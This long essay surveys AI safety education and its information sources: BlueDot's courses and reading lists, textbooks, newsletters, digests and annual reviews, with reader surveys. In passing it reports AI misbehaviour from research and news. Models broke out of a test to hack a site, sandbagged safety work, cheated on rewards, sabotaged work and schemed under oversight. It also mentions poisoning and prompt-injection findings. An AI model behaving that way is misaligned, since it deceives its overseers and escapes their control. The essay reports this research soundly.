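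The alignment course grew longer and then shorter. By October 2024, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Course* consisted of eight weeks of reading and four of project work, at about five hours a week. BlueDot also offered a shorter version, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Fast-Track*, which took about 15 hours over five days and last ran in February 2025. Its present course, BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, takes 30 hours over either six days or six weeks. In each unit, participants meet with about eight others for two hours. Those who want to do a project can apply for a separate programme.

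BlueDot has published several figures for the number of people it has taught:

| Date | Figure | Description |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | More than 2,000 | Alumni of AI Safety Fundamentals courses |
| 2025 | About 5,000 | People trained in technical safety, policy and biosecurity |
| March 2026 | More than 6,000 | Alumni |
| November 2026 | More than 10,000 | People trained since 2022 |

The 2025 figure comes from BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision*, and the March 2026 figure comes from Longterm Wiki's summary of BlueDot's home page. The four figures may not count the same thing, since "alumni" could mean people who finished a course, while "people trained" could include those who dropped out. If the last two are comparable, BlueDot taught about 500 people a month between March and November 2026. Shorter courses and more frequent starts would have made that rate easier to reach.

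Even by the lowest of these figures, BlueDot has taught about three to five times as many people as work full time on making AI go well, although some of its students studied only biosecurity. This comparison uses Erwan's estimate of two to three thousand full-time workers, given in the summary of an October 2026 interview on BlueDot Impact's blog.

Most participants seem to keep up with the reading. Jones reported that 74% attended the last reading session of the March 2024 round, up from an estimated 44% a year earlier, and that 36% submitted a project. He compared this with completion rates of 2% to 15% for typical eight-week online courses. In the next round, 67% attended the last reading session and 50% completed a project (Jones, 2024, *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*). Jones thought the lower attendance might be due to that round's extra week of reading.

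The small groups are probably a large part of the reason, though BlueDot also selects its participants, unlike most online courses. A software engineer who took the current course wrote in *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* that the discussions brought out disagreements in the field and kept the engineer on track through a busy few weeks. In Jones's survey, half of respondents named group discussion as one of the most valuable parts of the course.

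BlueDot spent about £600 per participant on its October 2024 course, and participants did not have to pay. AISafety.info's normal monthly budget of $12,000 would have covered about 15 participants. BlueDot says it has raised $71 million in total, far more than AISafety.info. This may be partly because the two organisations do different things, and BlueDot also makes grants and helps people find jobs. Donors may also find it easier to judge a project by how many people it has trained than by how many of its answers are still accurate.

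### How much of the old list survives

Ngo's reading lists from late 2021 and late 2022 can be compared with the core readings in nine sections of the current course. The counts exclude optional readings, the old introductory week and, for 2021, some alternative readings on one technique.

| | Late 2021 | Late 2022 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core works | 27 | 36 | 37 |
| Median year of publication | 2019 | 2020 | Probably 2025 |
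| Median age | 2 years | 2 years | About 1 year |
| Average reading time per item | 27 minutes | 18 minutes | 12 minutes |

The 2026 median is less certain than the others. BlueDot's outline lists titles without dates, so the estimate depends on when each work first came out, which is unclear for a few of the explanatory articles.

Between 2021 and 2022, Ngo kept 19 of his 27 core works, or about 70%. None of the 36 core works from 2022 is among the 37 core readings in 2026, though eight or nine would have remained if the course's organisers had kept replacing readings at the same rate. Paul Christiano's 2019 post "What failure looks like" is now an optional reading in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, while Ajeya Cotra's 2021 "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" moved from optional in 2022 to core in 2026. The sections left out of the count may include a few more old works, but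 they would not change the overall result.

Most of the change came when BlueDot Impact decided to design a new course. Its previous alignment course, as it stood after mid-2024, still included Nate Soares's 2015 essay "Four background claims" in *Unit 2* and "Zoom In", a 2020 article on how neural networks build complex features from simpler ones, in *Unit 6*. Both had been on Ngo's 2021 list.

The readings are also much shorter than they were. Part of the change is only in the estimated reading times, because Ngo cut his estimate for Bostrom's chapter from 45 minutes to 25. Participants in 2024 complained that the estimates were too low, and Jones said that BlueDot was looking for material that people could read faster. In some sections of the 2026 course, exercises take at least as long as the reading. BlueDot Impact's course outline lists 40 minutes of reading out of a total of an hour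 and 40 minutes for the section on evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves).

### What BlueDot added and dropped

The course had no section on evaluations in 2021, but it now has a whole unit on detecting danger, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3*. The unit's optional readings cover tests of whether models can carry out cyberattacks or help people make biological weapons. Participants also read about how AI companies test their models. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* has a section on filtering dangerous material out of training data.

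A later unit, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5*, starts from the assumption that some of these measures will fail. Participants read about AI control and about filters that block harmful requests and answers. The next section covers four ways AI could cause a catastrophe, including helping a small group seize power and enabling a pandemic. Ngo's core lists concentrated on systems that pursue the wrong goals. The 2026 course covers a wider range of dangers but spends less time on each proposed solution.

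BlueDot's cuts include much of the core reading on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check. In 2021, Ngo gave the topic a week, with two hours of core reading on methods such as having two AI systems debate each other. It now shares 25 minutes of core reading with two general research agendas in the section on further safety techniques. The research on debate remains as optional reading.

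Some topics have moved to other courses. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* covers what drives AI progress and whether it could speed up suddenly, and governance has its own course.

The mathematical work on agent foundations disappeared more gradually. In 2021 it had two core readings, totalling about 55 minutes. In late 2022 it had 25 to 30 minutes of reading, and Ngo noted that researchers disagreed about its relevance to deep learning systems. By early 2023 the default course had no reading on it, but groups could study it instead of governance in the last week. A facilitator's guide to that round, *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, put the optional reading at about 100 minutes, more than in 2021 or late 2022.

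BlueDot's October 2024 course left out agent foundations, developmental interpretability (the study of how a model's structure changes during training) and shard theory (which describes an agent as driven by many context-dependent influences rather than by a single goal). According to Longterm Wiki's *Not Covered*, BlueDot published brief introductions to all three on its blog instead. None of the 37 core readings from 2026 is about agent foundations.

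Shah had also often skipped conceptual alignment research, so someone who relied on his newsletter and then on the later courses could easily have underestimated how much work there was on it. After BlueDot dropped the topic, one experienced reader was tempted to build a separate course on it for people who already knew the basics, but expected that deciding what to include would be very hard.

Readings on the newer topics are harder to keep current. Soares's essay stayed on the list for years because it makes general claims about intelligence, whereas a test of a particular model becomes outdated much sooner. The optional readings on evaluations include Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, and none of the 37 core titles clearly dates from 2026. The list was probably very current when BlueDot compiled it, but it has become less so since.

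BlueDot has made some changes to the course. Two copies of the outline differ in the order of the third and fourth units, and only one has a section on monitoring AI in use. It isn't clear which copy is newer.

### Why BlueDot revised the course and wrote its own readings

BlueDot Impact has published its reasons for changing the course, and some have little to do with research. The team said in *June 2024 alignment course updates* (2024) that it had removed the introductory week on machine learning because participants confused it with the icebreaker meeting held at the same time. It moved the essential material into the first week.

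The team also added a session on robustness to deliberate attacks, control, and "unlearning" (removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model). It considered robustness and unlearning active research areas that the course had missed, and control had never fitted well in the week on governance. Another reason was that most of BlueDot's courses had eight sessions and this one had only seven.

BlueDot made smaller changes more often. Between March and June 2024, it replaced individual readings and exercises to reflect three months of progress. It asked participants to rate each reading and used low scores to decide what to replace. For the March round, the *Template Session Plan* instructed facilitators to copy each week's activities just before they met their group, because BlueDot often improved the plans during the course.

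Each new round gives the organisers a deadline for revising the reading list, while AISafety.info's editors have no such deadline. If the organisers leave a bad reading on the list, a facilitator will soon have to explain it to a confused group. But the deadline only helps while the course keeps running. BlueDot held no round of the alignment course between March 2023 and March 2024, a year in which language models changed a great deal.

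Sometimes the team knew that a reading was poor but could not find a better one. Jones wrote that BlueDot had produced its own introduction to scalable oversight because it thought there was "no good alternative". It also publicly asked for better introductions to mechanistic interpretability. Wentworth had described this shortage two years earlier in his call for distillers, and BlueDot found some of the gaps while choosing readings for its course.

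BlueDot's own articles have lasted better than most of the other readings. Of the 16 core readings in three units of the previous alignment course, only three are among the core readings of 2026, and BlueDot wrote two of them, "What is AI alignment?" and "Introduction to Mechanistic Interpretability". The team can correct its own articles and write them to fit the time available. Outside articles may serve their original readers well but be too long for a course or assume too much knowledge.

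As a result, the list now looks a little like AISafety.info. Seven of the core and optional titles in the nine sections begin with "What is" or "What are", including "What is input data filtration in AI safety?" Some of these articles come just before the research they introduce, so participants can stop after the explanation or go on to the paper.

The broader reason BlueDot gave for its 2025 redesign was that OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, had convinced the team that AI progress had sped up. After interviewing more than 50 experts, the team planned a set of courses based on "defence in depth", which means using several layers of protection in case one fails. That plan accounts for much of the new material on control and society's defences, so the 2026 list reflects BlueDot's view of what the field needs as well as what researchers have published.

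### Copies and local versions

Anyone can reuse BlueDot's curriculum, and student groups have done so from the start. The *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, adapted from the early Cambridge syllabus, includes Shah's summary of a long report by Eric Drexler as optional reading. Students could read the summary instead of the whole report, and it remained useful long after it appeared in a newsletter.

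Other groups copy BlueDot's courses, so the material reaches many more people than BlueDot's own figures show, but the copies do not automatically include later revisions. In autumn 2025, TAISI, an AI safety group in Toronto, used a near copy of BlueDot's previous alignment course. Ngo put a notice at the top of his 2022 curriculum saying it was obsolete and linking to the next version, but groups that have made their own copy will not see such a notice unless they go back to the original.

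Other groups maintain their own versions. MAIA, a student group at MIT, published one curriculum for spring 2026, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), and another for the summer. Both last eight weeks, but MAIA renamed the week on AI's current trajectory "Trends & Timelines" for the summer. MAIA sets no work outside the weekly meetings, which makes the course easier to fit around a degree but leaves less time for reading than the two hours of preparation that Ngo expected.

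### Textbooks and university courses

The writers on a reading list may use the same word in different ways. A textbook can avoid this by keeping to one set of terms. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, has published one called *AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, by Dan Hendrycks, who once summarised research on robustness for Shah's newsletter. The book draws on established subjects such as safety engineering and economics, and suits advanced undergraduates and postgraduates.

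The Center has also taught courses based on the book. Its *Featured Projects* page lists work by participants in spring and summer 2025, who spent their last four weeks on projects. In October 2026 it launched a free course on Coursera, a large online learning platform. This course could reach many more people than small groups can, but if Jones's figures for online courses are a guide, most people who enrol will not finish.

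The *AI Safety Atlas*, from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), is a textbook on technical alignment and governance. The course directory *Self study* describes it as a structured narrative in which each concept builds on earlier ones. Arbital's founders also wanted concepts to build on each other, but a textbook needs only one path through the material.

Olah and Carter doubted that a lone textbook writer could clear a field's research debt. A textbook is also harder to revise than a reading list. BlueDot can replace a link in a few minutes, while a textbook writer has to rewrite the passage, check every later chapter that relies on it, and leave copies already in print unchanged.

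University lecturers can redesign a course each time they teach it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak taught CS 2881, an AI safety course, at Harvard in autumn 2025. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), he said it would focus on measurement and scale. He expected evaluations to play a large part because people can improve what they can measure, and because harmful behaviour such as cheating is often hard even to define. He wanted students to ask whether each danger and each safety method would get better or worse as AI systems grew.

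Barak listed about 20 questions, from what "scheming" means to how AI might affect warfare, and warned that the class would probably not cover many of them. His entrance task was much harder than anything BlueDot required. Applicants had to reproduce a version of the research on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Barak offered to refund up to $40 of their computing costs. The research had first appeared that February, and applicants had to submit their work by 4 August.

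Only students at Harvard and MIT could apply for the course, however, and Barak limited numbers to protect the quality of discussion and because computing power was short. One reader asked him to record the classes for everyone else. *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025), a five-day course held at Oxford that October, was also mainly for people at the university. Fazl Barez taught it, with guest lectures by researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Neel Nanda.

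| Format | Who revises it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's courses | BlueDot's staff, with advice from experts | Every few months in 2024, then a full redesign in 2025 |
| MAIA's curriculum | A student group | By term in 2026 |
| *AI Safety, Ethics and Society* | The Center for AI Safety | Unclear |
| *AI Safety Atlas* | CeSIA | Unclear |
| Barak's course | Barak | Whenever he teaches it |

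In *Who we are*, BlueDot Impact promises only to update its courses "regularly". In 2024 it expected to run the alignment course every four months, so readers could predict fairly well when the next revision would come. People can now start at almost any time, so the team has no fixed date by which it must check the whole list.

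## Which newsletters and reviews keep pace in 2026?

Several AI safety publications kept to their schedules in 2026, but the most punctual ones mainly covered companies and governments. Readers who wanted to know how a new alignment method worked depended largely on one monthly digest and a few bloggers.

### Newsletters that come out on time

The Center for AI Safety, which also produced the textbook and the Coursera course, publishes the AI Safety Newsletter. Issues 75 to 86 came out between 17 June and 24 November (Center for AI Safety, 2026). The first two gaps were 19 and 15 days, and from 21 July an issue came out every second Tuesday. Laura Hiscott and Dan Hendrycks are credited on all twelve issues, and Alice Blair is also credited on two.

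Shah wrote for technical researchers, but the Center tells readers they need no technical background. Most of the twelve headlines are about new models, elections, lawsuits and cyberattacks. Research comes up mainly when it is already news. One issue covered two technical reports on an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Another, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, ended its list of topics with a benchmark that measures how often models cheat.

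The Center covers research in a separate publication, the ML Safety Newsletter. In *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation*, for example, it briefly summarises one result and then explains the research behind it. People who subscribe only to the fortnightly newsletter could easily assume they are getting both.

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, sends out a weekly briefing. An issue from summer 2026, *DeepSeek’s boss just made the case for export controls*, covered a bill in Congress, a resignation at a government agency and the supply of chips to China. It also reported the Hugging Face hack, as a problem for policymakers. In the same issue, the editors asked readers whether they preferred to receive the briefing at 10am or 11am.

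Zvi Mowshowitz publishes a much longer weekly round-up, along with separate posts on single subjects, and he covers news quickly. On 4 November, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. By 12 November, Mowshowitz had written a post about it, which he linked to in *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The Center's newsletter of 10 November led with the US midterm elections.

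Mowshowitz covers almost everything to do with AI. His round-up *AI #157*, from late February, has 34 sections, including some on robot vacuum cleaners, jobs and an AI summit in India. Only a few concern alignment research. He quotes some people at length because, he says, "no one ever clicks links". He guesses that quoting a passage raises the chance of someone reading it in full from about 1% to 25%. Shah's low click-through rate in 2021 supports Mowshowitz's claim about links.

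To keep his pace, he has to postpone some subjects. In February he had four overdue posts, including one on Anthropic's revised safety policy and its risk report of more than 100 pages. In October he wrote in *AI #189* that he was putting off another subject "for triage reasons". By *AI #197*, on 3 December, he was working seven days a week and still behind.

A newsletter with a single writer also depends on that person's availability. Mowshowitz posted five times a week for many months, then cut back in late May because he had another project and thought AI news was in a lull (*AI #170*). He does not write while travelling, so his coverage of breaking news stopped for several days during a conference in October (*AI #188*). In November he took his first real holiday and queued some posts in advance. Afterwards he thanked his wife and family and said he did not know whether he could do the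 work without them (*AI #196*).

### A monthly digest of papers

The publication most like the Alignment Newsletter is AI Safety at the Frontier, a monthly digest that Johannes Gasteiger started about two years ago. It was still active in November, when *Paper Highlights of October 2026* (Gasteiger, 2026) listed eight subjects. Gasteiger calls the selection subjective in the subtitle. In an earlier issue, *Paper Highlights February 25*, he says he mainly covers machine learning papers about frontier models, meaning the most capable ones.

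Gasteiger explains much more than the fortnightly newsletter does. His issue *Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) covers seven papers. A typical entry describes the problem, the experiment and its results, then gives reasons for caution.

One entry concerns a study of whether models learn to misbehave from reading about misbehaving AI. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (pieces of text), and changed only the material about AI. They then gave the models multiple-choice questions about situations where an AI could deceive people or seek power:

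| Text about AI in the training data | Share of misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 45% |
| Removed | 31% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% |

The extra documents made up only about 1% of the training data. Gasteiger reports that most of the benefit remained after the researchers had trained the models to be helpful assistants. He points out that the models were small, that the researchers trained each version only once, and that choosing an answer is different from acting on it. He also mentions that, after the later training, the models that had read extra stories about bad AI were less misaligned than the ordinary ones, which the researchers could not explain.

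In Shah's terms, this entry is an explanation rather than an advertisement, because it lets readers decide how far to trust the 9% figure. They could not do that from the headline result alone.

Gasteiger also compares papers. In January, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had separately published work on probes, which are small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. He noticed that both companies had arrived at nearly the same system, in which a probe that needs little compute checks all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a slower language model. Anthropic's probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and DeepMind's system did well when it passed on 8%. He added that Anthropic had tested its system on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, while DeepMind had tried the harder problem of cyberattacks, and that neither had dealt with a model trying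 to evade the probe.

Like Shah, Gasteiger does research at an AI company. He says in his social media profile that he works on alignment at Anthropic and that his opinions are his own (Gasteiger, 2025). The job presumably keeps him close to the research, but it also gives him an interest in whose papers do well. Five of the seven papers in the January issue list Anthropic as an affiliation.

That may reflect his subject, because Anthropic publishes a lot of safety research on frontier models. He does not seem to go easy on his employer either. One of the five papers tested whether auditors could spot models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage its work. An auditor using automated tools found all three, but Gasteiger stresses that the automated tool alone flagged only the most blatant one, and that the models made no attempt to hide. Readers still cannot see which papers he considered and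 left out.

The Center for AI Safety raised a broader form of this worry in its November issue, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. The Center described Anthropic's leadership as roughly the only funder of AI safety organisations, and argued that researchers hold back criticism for fear of losing money or jobs. The Center also has an interest in this dispute, since it led a statement against Anthropic that the same issue publicised.

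A fourth publication, The Guardrail (2026), tries to be more systematic. It began in January as a weekly digest, and its editors choose ten papers for each issue from everything they review. For the week of 12 to 18 January, they chose from 731 papers and published the next day. At Shah's rate of five minutes per item, one person would need about 60 hours to screen that many, so software probably does much of the sorting.

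The Guardrail summarises each paper in one sentence, which is enough to tell a specialist that the paper exists. One summary describes a benchmark as "challenging and insightful" and adds that it reveals critical limitations in the best models, without naming the limitations.

| | Interval | Writers | Selection | Longest normal wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Newsletter | Two weeks | Two or three | News for non-specialists | Two weeks |
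| Mowshowitz's round-ups | One week | One | Anything important about AI | One week, unless he postpones it |
| AI Safety at the Frontier | One month | One | Papers on frontier models | About five weeks |
| The Guardrail, early 2026 | One week | Not named | Ten papers from about 700 | One week |

### What happened to the research of October 2026

October is a useful month for comparing these publications because the Center, Mowshowitz and Gasteiger all published during it or just afterwards. There is no agreed list of the month's most important alignment research, so the comparison below covers four subjects from Gasteiger's highlights, which favours his digest, and three pieces of work that are not in his list of contents.

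The result that caused the most excitement came from Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. He argued that most neurons in large language models have one main function. Many researchers, including Cammarata, had believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, but he now argued that they had misread the early evidence.

A second subject was how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. The other two were about training. In reinforcement learning, a model sometimes earns its reward by cheating. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a method called GRAFT, which uses two adapters (small sets of extra weights). When a monitor catches the model cheating, GRAFT updates only one adapter, which the researchers can later remove. Cheating that the monitor misses affects both adapters, so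 the method works only if the removable one has learned a general habit of cheating. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) deals with a related danger, that reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's tendency to behave differently when it is under oversight.

The first of the three additions is a finding by Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its behaviour during training would change its future self. The second, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), uses several versions of an open model, OLMo-3, to trace how models come to tell users what they want to hear. The third, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), reviews other people's studies.

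| Subject | Gasteiger | Mowshowitz | Center for AI Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire on neurons | Highlight | Explained and assessed at length | Not a main topic |
| OpenAI's monitoring | Highlight | Sections in two round-ups | Not a main topic |
| GRAFT | Highlight | No heading | Not a main topic |
| Natural schemers | Highlight | No heading | Not a main topic |
| Apollo on GLM-5.3 | Not listed | Reported, mostly in quotations | Not a main topic |
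| Origins of sycophancy | Not listed | No heading | Not a main topic |
| Evidence for loss of control | Not listed | No heading | Not a main topic |

The column for Mowshowitz is based on his separate posts on Goodfire and GLM-5.3 and the contents lists of three round-ups, *AI #190*, *AI #192* and *AI #193*. The column for the Center is based on the topics listed at the top of its two October issues. Either newsletter could have mentioned a paper briefly further down, so an empty result means only that a reader skimming for alignment research would not have found the paper.

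The Center published both issues on schedule. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, on 13 October, covered voluntary safety commitments, a campaign to slow AI down and the new Coursera course. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*, on 27 October, covered security holes that people had found with the help of AI, including one in PHP, a programming language used by a large majority of websites. These were sensible choices for the general public, but a researcher who read both issues would have learned little about the month's new alignment methods.

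Mowshowitz did best on work that people were already arguing about. In *I Can See Everything*, he quotes Cammarata's main claims, including an estimate that about 90% of neuron "poles" in one open model have one main function. He then contrasts the enthusiasm of OpenAI staff with the reactions of interpretability researchers, who mostly thought the work was fine. He takes a middle view, calling it an important advance but warning that the apparent jump from 1.7% to 90% of neurons being interpretable rests on figures that aren't directly comparable. A newcomer would learn what Cammarata had found and how seriously to take the excitement.

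His coverage of Apollo's finding, in *Misaligned!*, is thinner. He quotes Apollo at length, including that the behaviour appeared in one or two of every thousand test runs and that Apollo came across it by accident. He is somewhat sceptical that the finding is new, adding that any model sufficiently aware of its training would reason this way. The coverage includes little about how Apollo looked for such reasoning.

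Mowshowitz's rule helps explain the difference. In mid-October he said he would write a full report on Google's latest model only if it was good enough or people discussed it enough. Discussion is a reasonable guide to what his readers want explained, but a technical paper that nobody argues about can easily go unnoticed. Gasteiger's digest is most useful for papers like GRAFT, because he picks from the research itself.

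Of the work that appears in neither column, the review of evidence for loss of control is probably the most serious omission for a newcomer. The review grades how well each study supports its claim. It compares two studies from 2025 on whether AI can copy itself and keep running without human help. Pan and colleagues offer weak support, while Black and colleagues tested the necessary skills one at a time and found that models fell short. Neither study showed a model completing the whole process under realistic conditions. Reading about either study alone would have given someone the wrong impression.

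### Who does the Alignment Newsletter's job now?

No single publication does everything that Shah's newsletter did for researchers. Gasteiger explains individual papers and gives an outside view of their weaknesses, but he covers seven or eight a month. That is about 90 a year, or 7% of the number of safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted at ten conferences in 2025. Because he focuses on machine learning, he also leaves out most forum posts and most work on agent foundations, which Shah often skipped too.

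Bloggers explain some of the rest, irregularly and usually for a wider audience. Within days of Goodfire's announcement, Dean Ball published the essay *The Beauty of Something Grown*, in which he introduced general readers to mechanistic interpretability and warned that Cammarata might be wrong about what his discovery meant. On social media, Ball had called the day of the announcement perhaps one of the most important in the history of deep learning.

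The blog Astral Codex Ten is better on method. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* explains an August 2026 paper by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated constantly on tests but still refused to help with a terrorist plot. It stopped refusing only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. The essay contrasts this with the 2025 work on emergent misalignment, where the bad behaviour spread without such limits. The comparison shows that bad training can spread in at least two quite different ways, which neither paper could have shown alone.

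Another post on the same blog, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, lists methods that the writer compiled as a personal reference. It starts with the simplest, averaging a network's activity while it processes examples of cats and treating the result as a direction that means "cat". Like Shah's early summaries, the list was a by-product of the writer's learning, so readers can't count on a similar one for the next subject.

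None of these writers seems to maintain anything like Shah's spreadsheet, so someone who wants to know about a 2024 paper has to search back issues and hope that one of the writers covered it.

### Reviews that take months

A yearly review can cover more and has time to sort the material, but a result from January may have to wait until December. From 2016 to 2021, a writer using the name Larks published a long review every December. Larks compared each research organisation's output with its budget to help donors decide where to give. The field lost its best-known annual review when the last edition appeared, and its best-known newsletter about seven months later with Shah's final issue.

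The *Shallow Review* later took over part of this work, and its 2025 edition was the third. It sorts papers and posts by research agenda, so it is the nearest thing to an up-to-date version of Shah's categories. It is useful for choosing a research topic, but its writers seldom have time to check whether the papers it lists are right.

Policy groups publish shorter annual lists. *AI Safety Research Highlights of 2025*, from the US group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), begins with signs that models could help people make weapons and what the group describes as the first reported espionage campaign run by AI. Its selection shows which research mattered in Washington, where a new training method would get less attention.

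The largest review is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Bengio's team published two shorter Key Updates in between. In the abstract for the first, they wrote that the field was "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", and that important changes could happen within months, and sometimes weeks.

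The first update covered what AI systems could do and the risks this created, and the second covered ways of reducing those risks. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that attackers who hid malicious instructions in a model's input could still get past its safeguards within ten attempts about half the time. It also found that at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year before.

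Two results show how much the delay can vary. The paper on emergent misalignment appeared in February 2025, and Gasteiger made it his paper of the month. Bengio and colleagues mentioned it nine months later, in one sentence of the *Second Key Update*. But they covered research on "poisoning", in which an attacker plants documents in a model's training data, almost as quickly as Gasteiger did. He included it in his highlights for October 2025, and the update reported in November that 250 documents could be enough to poison a model.

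The update gives each of these studies only a sentence or two, with references. A government official can learn from it what attackers can do, but a researcher would have to read the original papers to find out how. Its advantage is that it brings many findings together. The 250 documents appear as part of an argument that breaking safeguards may be getting easier relative to building them, which an official could not get from any of the papers alone.

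The update took far more people to produce than a newsletter does. It lists 13 writers, 23 senior advisers and a secretariat of 13, besides Bengio and an advisory panel with representatives from 30 countries. The secretariat's members work at the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, so the project does not rely on one person's spare time. The project had also planned a change of leadership, with two members of the writing group, Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, already listed as interim leads for 2026.

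## What did readers gain, and did shared summaries make them think alike?

Counts of subscribers, visitors and enrolments show how many people a project reached, but a subscriber may never open an issue and a student may forget the course within a month. Hardly anyone seems to have tried to measure the effect on readers, which requires finding out what they knew, believed or did afterwards and estimating what would have happened without the summary. The best evidence comes from a few small surveys, one study of introductory readings, and BlueDot's research into what its graduates did next.

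### What the newsletter's readers valued

Shah mainly wanted to tell technical researchers about work outside their own subfields. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, he called this the newsletter's most important and most uncertain benefit. He was more confident that the newsletter had improved the field's reputation, but he did not think that alone would have justified his time.

Shah's random sample of 25 subscribers is useful because he did not rely on keen readers to volunteer. Four of the 25 belonged to the community concerned with existential risk, which would suggest about 140 of all 889 subscribers, although a sample this small is compatible with anything from about 40 to 320. The sample gave him a rough idea of who subscribed, but not of what they had learned.

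Shah thought of four reasons why outsiders might subscribe: they understood more than he expected, they used only the links, the summaries gave them an illusion of understanding, or they enjoyed feeling part of an elite that could follow the jargon. He found only the first plausible. A second-year college student replied that the elite explanation might well apply, but also described looking up whatever was unclear in a summary and slowly building knowledge that way. Shah had hoped newcomers would learn like this without a mentor, though one reply isn't enough to tell how common it was.

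In 2021, Shah invited readers of *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* to take a survey. He received 66 responses, including at least one duplicate.

| Part of the newsletter | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Newsletter overall | 4.47 |
| Regular summaries | 4.27 |
| Highlights | 4.02 |
| Opinions | 3.95 |
| Source of interesting things to read | 3.91 |
| Long summaries of a single topic | 3.88 |

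Fewer than 3% of subscribers answered, and Shah could tell from the names that people in the field were more likely to reply than ordinary readers. The scale also leaned towards praise, with three favourable choices out of five: "useless", "meh", "fairly useful", "keep doing this" and "this is amazing!". The small gaps between the bottom four ratings may be due to chance. There is slightly better evidence that respondents rated the regular summaries above the opinions, which Shah had considered the key feature.

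When readers explained in their own words why they valued the newsletter, they most often said it helped them keep up with the field, especially with articles that were not on the Alignment Forum. This fits Shah's main aim and suggests that readers found out about papers they would otherwise have missed, but Shah did not test how much of the content they understood or remembered.

### Which introductions researchers liked

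Newsletter subscribers had already chosen to read about alignment. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) tested introductory material on people who mostly had not. They picked researchers at random from those who had published at three leading machine learning conferences in 2021, and about 28 took part. Each participant spent about three and a half hours reading or watching eight introductions to AI safety, and rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

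Jacob Steinhardt's blog posts "More is Different for AI" came first overall, followed by a talk by Vael Gates and an essay by Sam Bowman. Ajeya Cotra's "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" and a talk by Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI came last. In written comments, participants often objected to philosophical or speculative arguments and asked for empirical evidence. Cotra's essay is now core reading in BlueDot's course, which may still be a good choice because BlueDot's students apply to learn about the subject. But the study is a reason not to assume that an essay popular within the field will persuade other researchers.

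The ratings measure what people liked, which may differ from what changed their minds. Several LessWrong commenters on the study by Gates and Burns pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment, while Carlsmith and Cotra argue directly that AI could cause a catastrophe. A reader could enjoy Steinhardt's posts without changing their views. One commenter would have replaced the question about agreement with one about how much each piece had changed the reader's mind.

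The design also makes the exact ranking uncertain. Everyone received the introductions in the same order and could see who had written them. Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid the participants when they rated Gates's own talk, though Gates thought they had been happy to criticise it. When participants rated how much they liked each introduction, Steinhardt's averaged 5.7 and Gates's 5.4. A commenter calculated that a gap at least that large would appear about 29% of the time even if there were no real difference. The calculation treated the two sets of ratings as coming from different people, so a better test might give a different figure, but the order of the top two is still uncertain.

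Another of Gates's projects came closer to measuring a lasting change. Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and its risks, then contacted them again five or six months later. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* reports that 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Asking after several months is clearly better than asking straight after the reading, but people are poor judges of what changed their minds, and a personal conversation is more like a course discussion than a newsletter.

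### What brought people into the field

The results of newcomer surveys depend heavily on where the organisers find respondents. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* uses data from a 2021 survey by AI Safety Support, a group that helped people enter the field. One organiser estimated from the timing of the answers that half the respondents came from Rob Miles's audience. Using this sample to rank what draws people to AI safety would probably make Miles's videos look enormously important, whether or not they were.

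The same organiser remembered that many survey respondents had asked for help or resources that already existed, and guessed from memory that they made up between 20% and 70% of the total. Even 20% would mean that many people who were interested enough to fill in a survey had not found material written for them.

Smaller inquiries have similar problems. Someone used the AGI Safety Fundamentals chat group to ask people with a background in machine learning what had first convinced them. Three people with that background answered, and all named Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Later, another person who had been asked pointed out that they had not mentioned the book themselves. The course assigned a chapter of *Superintelligence*, so its participants were unusually likely to know it.

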